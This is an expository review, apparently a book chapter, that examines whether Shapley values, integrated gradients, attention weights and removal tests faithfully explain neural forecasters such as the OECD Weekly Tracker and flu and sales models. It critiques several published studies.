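The theorems concern a user who sees only the attributions and must decide which of two descriptions, such as "rising" or "falling", fits the model's behaviour near a given input. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the user's decision rule by its success rate on the least favourable model of each kind. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can be relied on to do better than a coin toss, which scores 50% on both kinds. For any given attribution, infinitely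 many pairs of models share it but behave differently.

As an example of the risk, they mention a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The theorems show that this conclusion does not follow from the values alone.

One assumption that limits the result is that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A baseline of zero searches meets this assumption if the question is about a few searches more or fewer, but last year's counts may not if they differ from this year's by less than the change in question.

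The other assumption is that the models are flexible enough to combine a given behaviour near the input with many different behaviours far from it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but CoSMo is more restricted. Its integrated gradients from a baseline of no searches equal count times gradient, so their signs show whether one more search for a term would raise or lower the forecast. The constraint doesn't give Shapley values this property, because they also depend on forecasts for other mixes of searches.

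The theorems concern the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a calculation for random polynomial models and experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. On average, the methods still failed to reveal the models' behaviour. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, a health official who wonders whether the flu estimate depends on news coverage could raise the counts for search terms affected by the news by 10% and recompute the estimate, without any attribution.

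### The OECD Weekly Tracker

The OECD's Weekly Tracker is the best-known economic forecasting model that combines search data, a neural network and Shapley values. *Tracking Activity in Real Time with Google Trends* (Woloszko, 2020) describes how it estimated GDP growth in 46 countries with a delay of five days, whereas official GDP figures are usually quarterly and appear a month or more after the quarter ends.

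The inputs were 215 Google Trends categories, such as "Autos and Vehicles", and 33 topics, such as "economic crisis". Google assigns searches to both, and a topic combines searches with the same meaning across languages. Woloszko chose them by judgement from a much larger set. He trained the network on quarterly data for all the countries together, with an indicator for each country, and then used weekly searches to estimate growth each week. The network's random starting weights strongly affected the results, so the tracker averaged the estimates of five networks.

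In simulations that used only earlier data for training, the tracker's typical error in the median country was 17% lower than that of an autoregressive model, which predicts growth from its own past values. The error ranged from 61% lower in Poland to 34% higher in Russia, and the tracker did worse in 11 of the 43 countries listed. It was most useful in early 2020, when past growth predicted poorly, though it captured only about 60% of the second-quarter fall in GDP. Once the standard economic indicators were available, models based on them were on average at least as good as the tracker.

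Woloszko used the SHAP software to explain the estimates. Searches about "unemployment", "investment" and "student loan" contributed the most. High interest in "unemployment", "crisis" and "recession" lowered the growth estimate, while interest in "investment" raised it, perhaps because people search for investments when they have money to spare. Searches about "unemployment benefits" were weakly linked to the estimate when few people made them and more strongly linked when many did. Woloszko suggests that hiring drives changes in employment in normal times and layoffs drive them in bad times.

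Woloszko wanted to make sure that the model did not rely on spurious patterns, and concluded that its patterns were "consistent with economic intuition". This check shows whether the list looks right. It could also help show whether the model describes the economy well, but only if the Shapley values are faithful to the network, which the check assumes.

The check would also have been hard to fail. Woloszko had selected the categories and topics for their economic relevance, so almost any ranking of them would look economically plausible. An unexpected sign would also have been easy to explain. If interest in "investment" had lowered the estimate, an economist could have suggested that people look for safe investments when they fear a recession. A stricter check would have been to write down the expected sign for each input before computing the Shapley values, and then count how many were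 wrong.

The names of the inputs can also mislead. Woloszko notes that in Canada the topic "unemployment benefits" consists mostly of French search terms and so reflects the labour market in Quebec. A large contribution from this topic to the Canadian estimate would look reasonable, even though most unemployed Canadians would not have influenced it.

The replacement rule matters because the tracker's inputs include "crisis", "economic crisis", "recession" and "economic news", which surge together. Woloszko describes a missing input as one that takes its average or another arbitrary value, which is independent replacement. The calculation therefore includes months when interest in "recession" is at a record high but interest in "economic crisis" is ordinary. Woloszko added up the Shapley values within groups such as economic anxiety and consumer goods for charts of the 2020 downturn. As with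 gradients, these totals are probably more reliable than the values for single topics.

Woloszko cautions that the contributions describe how the indicator is calculated, not what GDP is made up of. Searches contain more information about consumption than about industry, so consumption gets more weight in the tracker than in the economy.

The working paper's other tests check the growth estimates rather than the Shapley values. Woloszko compared the weekly figures with Google's data on people's movements and found that the two fell at about the same time in March 2020. Woloszko also trained the model on 1,300 random resamples of the data to obtain confidence intervals for growth. These models could also have provided intervals for the Shapley values, as Attolico's resampling did for integrated gradients, but the paper reports none. The abstract of the journal version, *Nowcasting with panels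 and alternative data* (Woloszko, 2024), likewise cites forecast simulations as the evidence of accuracy and mentions no test of the attributions.

The OECD later stopped publishing new estimates while it revised the tracker for the post-COVID economy, according to its *Weekly Tracker of GDP growth*. The data provider behind Alphacast's *Activity* dataset lists the series as discontinued, with the last figures dated 23 April 2023. Neither source cites faulty explanations as a reason.

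More recent evidence suggests that a neural network may not have been needed. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, found that traditional models tend to beat machine learning at nowcasting GDP, and that linear methods such as the Lasso and the Elastic Net did best among the machine-learning models. Computing each search term's contribution to a linear model's forecast requires no sampling, and no replacement rule beyond the choice of baseline.

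### Adding a significance test

Economists expect an estimated effect to come with a measure of its uncertainty. Joseph (2019), in *Shapley regressions*, proposes a way to provide one for any machine-learning model, in three steps. The analyst trains the model, computes Shapley values on data that the model has not seen, and then regresses the actual outcomes on those values:

*y* = β₀ + β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + error

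Each φ is an input's Shapley value for one observation. A coefficient near 1 means that outcomes rise one for one with the contribution the model assigns to the input. A coefficient indistinguishable from zero means that the contribution carries no detectable information about the outcome. If the model is linear, the procedure reduces to an ordinary regression. For non-linear models, Joseph warns that the conclusions often hold only within one region of the inputs.

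A Shapley regression would have improved on intuition for the tracker. It could have shown, for instance, that the contribution of "luggage" was unrelated to growth in later quarters. But it tests the model against real outcomes and can't show whether the attributions describe the model. In weeks 1 and 2 of the two-term example, sales were 6 and 2, and each network's Shapley values add up to exactly those numbers. Regressing sales on the values, without a constant, gives coefficients of 1 for both A and B in all three networks, although the values differ widely. Because of completeness, coefficients of 1 will fit well whenever a model forecasts well, however the attribution divides the forecast among the inputs.

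Joseph's framework also assumes that the inputs are independent, but search terms are far from independent. When the contributions of several terms rise and fall together, the regression can't separate their coefficients.

### Explaining the error instead of the forecast

The tracker's Shapley values treat each input as a single player. Some forecasting models use data from many periods, and an analyst may want to know when an input mattered as well as whether it did. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats each input at each time step as a separate player. Its weather model receives 24 hourly readings of each of 14 variables, which makes 336 players. For *NNN*, a player could be one group of search terms in one week.

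TempShap also divides up a different quantity, the negative of the squared forecast error, so an input gets a positive value if including it makes the forecast more accurate. Suppose a surge in searches for "rsv" lifts a flu estimate from 2% to 4%, but the official rate turns out to be 2%. An attribution of the forecast gives "rsv" +2 percentage points, whereas TempShap gives it −4 because the squared error rises from 0 to 4. TempShap would have been a good way to find the terms behind Google Flu Trends' failures, but it requires the official rate, so it can't explain a nowcast on the day it appears.

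Zhao and colleagues estimate Shapley values by sampling orders of the inputs, each paired with its reverse. The estimates always add up to the correct total and are right on average. If inputs interact only two at a time, one order and its reverse give the exact values. In their tests, the method was exact for linear forecasters after a single pair of orders. It was much less precise for one network trained on exchange rates, where the estimates were still changing noticeably with 64 pairs.

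Their main experiment concerns redundant inputs, such as two spellings of the same search term. They generated data in which two inputs were equally noisy copies of one signal, added six inputs of pure noise, and trained a network on all eight. They compared the credit each method assigned to the two copies with the loss of accuracy from removing both at once. The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

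| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Removing one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

When the copies were nearly identical, removing one at a time gave them only half of their correct combined credit, while TempShap gave them about all of it. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied too much between runs to tell the methods apart. In the fever-and-cough network, removing one term at a time gives too much credit.

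Simple arithmetic explains the 50%. Suppose a network gives two identical copies equal weight, and removing both raises the squared error from 0 to 1. Removing one copy shifts the forecast half as far, which raises the squared error by only ¼, so the two separate removals add up to half the total. Each copy's Shapley value is ½, the average of the ¾ by which it reduces the error when restored first and the ¼ when restored second, so the two values add up to 1. The shortfall in this idealised case comes from squaring the error. If we measure the change in the forecast instead, each removal accounts for half of it, and the two together account for all of it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about explaining errors than about explaining forecasts.

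It also confirms that the choice of players matters outside a made-up example. When Zhao and colleagues treated each input's whole history as one player, the exact Shapley values gave the two copies about 347% of their joint value. They point out that removing one copy's entire history while keeping the other's produces inputs far from anything in the data. The ranking of methods also depends on the replacement rule. In deletion tests on real weather, electricity and exchange-rate data, TempShap's ranking beat the one-at-a-time ranking in 26 of 27 runs when deleted values were replaced with averages, but in only 11 of 27 when they were replaced with values likely given the remaining data.

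## Attention weights and importance scores built into the forecaster

Some forecasters produce importance scores as they run, whereas gradients and Shapley values require extra computation on a trained network. Being part of the forecaster's computation does not by itself make a score faithful, because the forecast usually also depends on parts of the network that the score doesn't cover.

### A weighted average with changing weights

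Attention is the best-known source of such numbers. The network first turns each item of its input, such as a word or a week of data, into a list of numbers *h*. It then computes a score *e* for each item, converts the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

*c* = Σ αⱼ*hⱼ*, where αⱼ = exp(*eⱼ*) / Σ exp(*eₖ*)

The later layers take *c* as input. Attention computes new weights for every input, unlike a linear model, whose weights are fixed after training. Because the attention weights add up to 100%, they look like shares of the credit for the forecast.

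The effect of an item also depends on what the weight multiplies. Suppose a forecaster gives each term in the two-term example a fixed value, and its forecast of sales per search is the attention-weighted average of the two values. Two versions fit both observed weeks:

| | Week 1 | Even week | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast sales per search | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| A's weight, if A's value is 0.10 and B's is 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
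| A's weight, if A's value is 0 and B's is 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the even week, the first version gives B the larger weight, 0.6, although B adds nothing to the forecast. Multiplying each weight by its value would give the right contributions here. In most networks that would not be enough, because earlier layers have mixed information from different items.

### Attention over weeks in a flu forecaster

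Kondo, Ishikawa and Kimura (2019) applied attention to search data in *Sequence to Sequence with Attention for Influenza Prevalence Prediction using Google Trends*. Using data from six US states, they gave their model ten weeks of ILI rates and of Google Trends figures for a single word, "influenza". One recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, encodes these weeks, and a second forecasts the next four.

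For each of the four forecast weeks, attention assigns a weight to each of the ten input weeks. None of these 40 weights is for a search term. Each week's ILI rate and search figure enter the network together, so a large weight on last week would not show whether the ILI rate or the search figure mattered. The first network also processes the weeks in both directions, so its output for one week can contain information about all ten.

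Adding attention raised the average correlation with the official rates from 0.902 to 0.996. Kondo and colleagues suggest that the latest weeks matter most at the peak of an epidemic, that a longer history matters at other times, and that attention lets the model adjust. The attention weights could have supported this explanation, but the paper doesn't show them. It also doesn't compare the model with a version without search data, so the results don't show whether searches for "influenza" helped.

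### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in recurrent networks on language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

They first compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, using a correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both. They suspect that the recurrent network spreads information between words, so the attention weight at a word's position also reflects other words.

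Some of the agreement in the simpler model arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which makes each word's gradient proportional to its weight. Removing words one at a time avoids this problem, and its results also agreed much better with attention in the simpler model than in the more complex one. The simpler model processes each word separately. A forecaster could do the same with search terms, since they have no order, and its attention weights would probably behave more like the simpler model's.

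In its second experiment, "Attention is not Explanation" kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Other weights highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01. For many texts, very different weights gave nearly the same prediction, and even shuffling the weights at random often changed it little. Diabetes detection in hospital notes was an exception. There, changing the weights did affect predictions for the positive cases, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

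Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained network would produce them. Also, an average film review has 179 words, and many different sets of 179 weights can give the same prediction. In the first version of the two-term forecaster, only weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a forecast of 0.04. If there were a third term with a value of 0.04, putting all the weight on it would give the same forecast.

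"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. One checks whether attention matters by training the network with equal attention weights. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so the remaining tests leave them out. A second test retrains the network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. They varied little for sentences from film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes.

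For the third test, they trained a complete new network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less from the original's than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. The fourth test copies attention weights into a simple model that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights improve its predictions. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

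| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia type | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

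The original weights helped the simple model on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. This shows that attention picks out words that are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to be about one particular model, and Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the importance this test measures as "not model-dependent".

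The adversary is more relevant to faithfulness. Two trained networks can make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, so we can't infer from predictions alone which words a network attends to. But each set of weights may still be right for its own network. The two versions of the two-term forecaster also have different weights, and they compute the forecast differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful one.

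Later work mostly moved away from attention as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance weights for inputs should prefer attention to methods designed for that purpose, such as integrated gradients. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. After experiments with people, they still rejected it as a way to increase trust in a model and reliance on it, though these experiments tested usefulness rather than faithfulness. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) calls interpreting attention weights as importance "abstract and ill-defined". The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate unlikely to end soon.

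### Variable weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Attention over time steps can't distinguish the inputs within a step, as in the Tokyo model. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by adding a weight for each variable. At each time step, one small network computes the weights from all the variables together. A separate small network for each variable turns that variable's value into a vector, and the model multiplies each vector by the variable's weight and adds up the results.

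A variable's weight controls how much of its vector enters this sum. It doesn't show what the later layers do with the vector, or whether the variable raises or lowers the forecast. A variable can also affect the forecast when its own weight is zero, because the weights depend on all the variables. For example, a surge in searches for "cough" could change the forecast by shifting weight from "basketball" to "fever".

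In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Arik and Pfister (2021) report that, for retail sales, promotions and national holidays had the largest weights among the inputs known in advance, and the store and the item had the largest weights among the fixed characteristics. The model computes these two sets of weights separately, and each set adds up to 1, so a weight from one can't be compared with a weight from the other.

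On hourly traffic data, the model's attention to past time steps peaked about every 24 hours. Arik and Pfister suggest that displaying such weights can build trust because the output "confirms expected known patterns". Matching expectations makes the weights plausible, but it doesn't show that they reflect how the model forecasts, because a retailer would expect promotions to rank near the top however the model used them.

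The design would suit a flu model with a few hundred search categories better than one with millions of terms, since every variable needs its own network.

### Forecasts made of trends and cycles

N-BEATS (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) forecasts a series from its own past and shows the forecast as the sum of a trend and a seasonal pattern. The trend is a simple curve, such as a quadratic, and the seasonal pattern is a sum of sine and cosine waves. Neural networks compute the coefficients of both.

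The trend and seasonal parts add up to a single model's forecast, but they don't show which past values produced their coefficients. The split is also partly arbitrary because both parts include a constant, and raising one constant by 10 while lowering the other by 10 leaves the forecast unchanged. For their published results, Oreshkin and colleagues took the median forecast of 180 models, and the median trend and median seasonal pattern need not add up to that forecast.

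*Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) extends the model with a third part for outside data and tests it on electricity prices. In a flu forecaster, this part could show how much the searches contributed in total, but not how much each term contributed.

FreqLens displays a contribution for each of several repeating cycles. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FreqLens*, let the model adjust the lengths of 32 cycles and select eight for each forecast. A separate network computes each cycle's contribution, and the contributions add up to the model's frequency part. They prove that these contributions satisfy completeness and equal the Shapley values. But the proof covers only the frequency part, and the forecast also includes a residual part, an ordinary network that receives the whole input:

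*ŷ* = α · (sum of the cycles' contributions) + (1 − α) · (residual part)

α averaged 0.65 on weather data and 0.59 on traffic data. The researchers interpret this as the cycles explaining about 60% of the prediction, but that share depends on the size of the two parts as well as on the weight α. When the researchers removed the eight most important cycles, the weather forecast changed by only about three millionths of a standard deviation. They attribute the small changes partly to removing individual cycles rather than the whole frequency part. But the model selects only eight cycles by default, so removing eight should remove the whole frequency part.

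If the test worked as described, the contributions explain almost none of the forecast. Without the residual part, the mean squared error on traffic rose from 0.27 to 3.14, which supports the same conclusion.

Chen and colleagues also present the cycle lengths as discoveries, but their results on traffic and weather data are not good evidence that the model learned the cycles from the data. On hourly traffic data, all five training runs ended with cycles of about 24.6 and 11.8 hours, close to a day and half a day. But the model starts with 32 lengths evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 96 hours. If the scale includes both ends, two of these starting lengths are about 24.3 and 11.5 hours, so the model had nearly the same cycles before training began. On the weather data, every run found a "weekly" cycle of 160 hours, which is exactly the longest the model allows.

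### News stories as explanations of the economy

*Using Transformers and Reinforcement Learning to Narrate the Business Cycle* (Larsen and Thorsrud, 2025) presents a model that combines Norwegian economic data with articles from the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*. The model estimates how much demand, supply and noise contribute to the business cycle, and illustrates each quarter with one news story.

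The researchers trained the model on simulated economies in which they had decided how news relates to demand and supply. On real data, the simplest version tries thousands of articles each quarter and selects the one that makes the model's estimates of past GDP growth most accurate. The selected article does affect the estimate for the current quarter. But with thousands of candidates, an article can fit well by chance, so a good fit doesn't show that the event in the article moved the economy.

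Larsen and Thorsrud checked the model more thoroughly than most builders of interpretable forecasters:

- They shuffled either the news or the economic data in the simulations. Each roughly doubled the error of the business-cycle estimates, so the trained model used both. But when they removed one of these inputs and retrained the model, the error rose by only about 20% without news and 4% without economic data.
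- They labelled 90 training articles by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 79% of the time. This tests the training data rather than the explanations.
- They compared the demand and supply estimates with those of a standard economic model. About 70% of the demand estimates and 82% of the supply estimates fell within its range. They had used the same kind of model to simulate the training data, so this mainly shows that the network learned what they taught it.
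- They replaced every article with the same meaningless sentence. Real news gave errors roughly 25% lower, which is good evidence that the articles' content matters.

Larsen and Thorsrud also tried a more elaborate selection rule that favours, among other things, stories similar to earlier ones. It chose an article of the same class (demand, supply or noise) as the simple rule in 65% of quarters, so in the other 35% the class depended on the rule. They say that the model applies an economic theory that the user supplies and does not identify causes on its own.

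### Additive models

An additive model leaves no part of the forecast outside the displayed numbers. It computes

*ŷ* = *b* + *f*₁(*v*₁) + *f*₂(*v*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*v*ₙ)

where each *f* depends on the count of only one search term. It can be a small neural network, and the linear term model is the special case in which every *f* is a straight line. A term's contribution is the value of its function this week minus the value at the baseline. This is exact and equals the Shapley value, because a term's effect does not depend on the others.

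A separate function for each of ten million terms would be impossible to fit. The terms can instead share one network *g*, as in the alternative to CoSMo that converts each embedding into a rate before adding up:

*ŷ* = Σ *v(s)* · *g*(*e(s)*)

As in a linear model, an additive model's exact contributions can still be arbitrary when search terms move together. One model can attribute the whole fall in sales between the two example weeks to term A, and another that fits equally well can attribute it to term B.

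Because the model is additive, it can't represent interactions. In the fever-and-cough example, the additive model with the smallest squared error predicts an ILI rate of 0% when neither search rises, 2% when one does and 4% when both do, instead of 1%, 1% and 5%. If the shared-rate model's rates can't be negative, it also can't fit the two example weeks exactly. Its best fit forecasts 5.1 and 3.4 sales instead of 6 and 2.

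In practice, the loss of accuracy varies. Oreshkin and colleagues compared a version of N-BEATS that separates trend and season with an unrestricted one. On 100,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, both had an average percentage error of 11.17%. On tourism data, the error was 18.97% for the restricted version and 18.47% for the unrestricted one. These results are encouraging, but requiring a model to add up the effects of separate search terms is much stricter. N-BEATS only adds up temporal patterns, and the networks that determine those patterns can combine the inputs in any way.

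The evidence from search data on whether additivity reduces accuracy is mixed. The Gaussian process of Lampos and colleagues, which is additive over clusters of terms, was more accurate than their linear model, but in Mulc and Steele's flu experiment, logistic regression had more than four times CoSMo's error. That gap probably overstates the effect of additivity, because logistic regression also cannot learn a flexible rate for each term. A fairer comparison would train the shared-rate model on the same flu data. Grouping terms with similar embeddings into a few thousand clusters would make the training computationally feasible, but would give every term in a cluster the same rate.

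## Testing an attribution by removing inputs

Different attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Completeness can't settle such disagreements, so removal tests compare a ranking with the model's behaviour. If a ranking puts the inputs that drive a forecast first, removing the top-ranked inputs should change the forecast more than removing others.

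### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes inputs one at a time, starting with the most important according to the attribution, and recomputes the prediction after each removal. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a widely used version for image classifiers, along with an insertion test, which starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. They wanted a measure that does not depend on what people expect to see. For example, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, and an explanation that highlights the grass would then be correct.

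For a forecast *F*(*v*), let *v*₋ₖ be the week's counts without the *k* top-ranked terms, and *v*₊ₖ the counts with only those *k* terms. The two curves are

*D*(*k*) = |*F*(*v*) − *F*(*v*₋ₖ)| and *I*(*k*) = |*F*(*v*) − *F*(*v*₊ₖ)|

With a faithful ranking, the deletion curve *D* rises quickly and the insertion curve *I* falls quickly. The usual summary is the area under each curve. Because the curves use absolute values, they discard the direction of the change, so a ranking gets full credit for a term that supposedly raised the forecast even if removing that term raises the forecast further.

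Both tests need something to replace a missing input. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that pixels on a blank background can form misleading shapes. An oval patch, for example, might lead the classifier to predict a balloon. They started insertion from a blurred image, which raised the scores of all the methods. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

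*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its first steps stay close to the real input, while insertion starts far from it. This difference would matter a lot for CoSMo, because the first step of an insertion test would give the network a week in which people searched only for the top-ranked term, and that kind of input makes term scores unreliable.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

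DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, score a selected set of words *r* in a text *x* with two measures:

comprehensiveness = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*r* alone)

Here *F* is the probability of the class that the model predicted. Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction depended on the selected words. Sufficiency is close to zero if those words alone are enough to produce the prediction, so lower is better. The scores for a whole ranking are the averages of each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

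An explanation can do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. The fever-and-cough network estimates 5% when both searches rise and 1% otherwise. Suppose both rise and an explanation lists only "fever". Removing "fever" lowers the estimate by four points, the highest possible comprehensiveness. But "fever" alone gives only 1%, so sufficiency is also four points, which is poor. In a second network, a rise in either search is enough for an estimate of 5%. Removing "fever" then changes nothing, while "fever" alone gives the full 5%. The missing "cough" therefore affects only the sufficiency score in the first network and only the comprehensiveness score in the second.

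The benchmark also includes words that people marked as evidence, so it can compare plausibility with faithfulness. These are the results for film reviews:

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

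Attention matched people's judgments most closely, but LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness. LIME may have an advantage because it fits a simple model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the text, and those copies resemble the altered texts used in the tests.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for the sets of words with the best scores. Given the same amount of computing, only one of their methods consistently beat trying random sets and keeping the best, and LIME and integrated gradients did not. An analyst who chooses an explanation by its score can't also use that score as independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

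### A deletion test on sales forecasts

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) applied deletion and insertion to a neural network that forecasts grocery sales. The data cover 174,685 series, each with the daily sales of one product in one shop of the Corporación Favorita chain. The network receives 90 days of sales and promotions for a series and forecasts the next 16 days.

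Kechyn drew 30 series at random, ranked the input positions in each by attributed importance, and compared this order with a random one. A positive gap in the table means the attribution order did better.

| Test | Average gap | Standard deviation between series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The attribution method, SHAP, compares each input with randomly drawn background data. Over five draws, the deletion gap ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 and the insertion gap from 0.269 to 0.284, so the choice of background matters little. These repetitions do not test whether the gaps would be similar for a retrained network.

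The average result is convincing, but the gaps vary widely between series. If the gaps are normally distributed, the attribution order does worse than random order in about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across the population of series, but warns against assuming it explains every series equally well. This matters to a shop manager deciding how much of one product to order, who needs the explanation for that product to be right.

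Random order is also easy to beat, because many of its steps remove days whose sales were already close to the replacement value, which hardly changes the input. Sorting the days by their distance from the replacement value, or by how recent they are, might do better than random order, and neither requires any knowledge of the network.

A more basic problem is that the test appears to evaluate a different method from the one the paper proposes. The proposed method starts with every input at a reference value and then reveals groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order. A group's contribution is the change in the forecast when the method reveals it. But the test ranks individual positions, which the group method does not score, and Kechyn mentions sampling a "SHAP background" for it. The text is inconsistent, because Kechyn also writes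 that SHAP is used only for plots and an analysis of promotions, and the caption of the results calls the attributions counterfactual. Most likely, the test supports the SHAP scores, which the paper criticises, and leaves the group contributions untested.

The group contributions always add up to the forecast minus the reference forecast, but they depend on the order in which the groups are revealed. In the fever-and-cough network, whichever search is revealed second gets all four points. Kechyn acknowledges this and uses one fixed order, whereas Shapley values average over all orders.

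Kechyn's conclusion that promotions contribute little to most forecasts also has a problem. It is based on the average size of the attributions on promotion days divided by their average size on other days, which had a median of 1.02 across 40 series. But this ratio can be 1 however strongly a model relies on promotions. Suppose a forecast is linear in promotions, the product is on promotion half the time, and the baseline is the average. Promotion days are then as far above the baseline as other days are below it, so the promotion input's attributions are the same size on both. Better evidence is that training the network without promotion data raised its error only from 0.6102 to 0.6137.

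### Harder comparisons than random order

A second test from 2026 suggests that recency can be a strong point of comparison. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) explained the forecasts of MOMENT, a large pretrained model, by ranking past time steps. They removed the top-ranked steps by replacing them with the dataset's average, then checked each future step of the forecast separately. A future step passed if its forecast changed by at least a minimum percentage, and by clearly more than when they removed random or low-ranked steps. The table gives the percentage of future steps that passed.

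| Ranking | ILI | Weather | Exchange rates | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic flow | 67.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 99.1 |
| Semantic flow plus a simple local model | 50.6 | 72.1 | 59.9 | 96.8 |
| TimeSHAP (Shapley values for sequences) | 44.4 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 99.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.1 | 48.5 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Attention | 15.6 | 54.2 | 13.3 | 21.8 |
| Random | 17.0 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 13.9 |

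The ILI forecasts use past ILI rates, not searches. Attention did slightly worse than random order on them, and integrated gradients did best.

Semantic flow is the new method. It measures how far the model's internal representation moves each time the window of past data advances by one step, and calls this distance *m*. The score of past step *j* for a forecast *h* steps ahead is

*S*(*j*, *h*) = Σ *m*ₜ₋₁₋ₐ · *w*ₕ(*a*), summed over *a* from 0 to *j* − 1

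where the weights *w* are positive and shrink with age. No term in this sum can be negative, so the score can only grow as *j* increases. The formula therefore puts the past steps in the same order for every series and every model. Taken literally, it ranks the oldest steps first, but the published map for weather gives most of the importance to recent steps, so the software presumably counts *j* in the other direction.

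If so, semantic flow ranks the steps by recency, and recency beats integrated gradients on three of the four datasets in the table and matches or beats TimeSHAP on all four. Recency may have another advantage in this test because it removes a continuous block of time, whereas a random order leaves neighbouring steps that the model can use to fill the gaps. Kechyn's comparison with random order does not show whether the SHAP ranking would beat recency.

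*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting weather networks, describes a more demanding test. It compares removing inputs in the order ranked by integrated gradients with removing them in random order and in order of size. The test never removes the latest value of the variable being forecast at the same location, because the network copies this value directly to its output and any ranking that put it first would look faithful. A test of a flu model that uses past rates would likewise need to keep last week's official rate.

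The same work also individually removes 166 input fields, such as temperature at one altitude. The resulting changes in the forecast correlated better with the fields' attributions than with the size of their values. This is stronger evidence for integrated gradients than outperforming random order.

### Inputs unlike any in the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the model off-distribution inputs, unlike anything in its training data. In the even week of the two-term example, deleting B changes the forecast from 4 sales to 6, 3 or 0.5, depending on the network. The table shows the changes from deleting each term.

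| Network | Change after deleting A | Change after deleting B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | −4 | +2 |
| Flat | −3 | −1 |
| Turning back | +0.5 | −3.5 |

A deletion test would rank A above B in importance for the first two networks and below B for the third, even though all three give the same forecasts for every observed mix.

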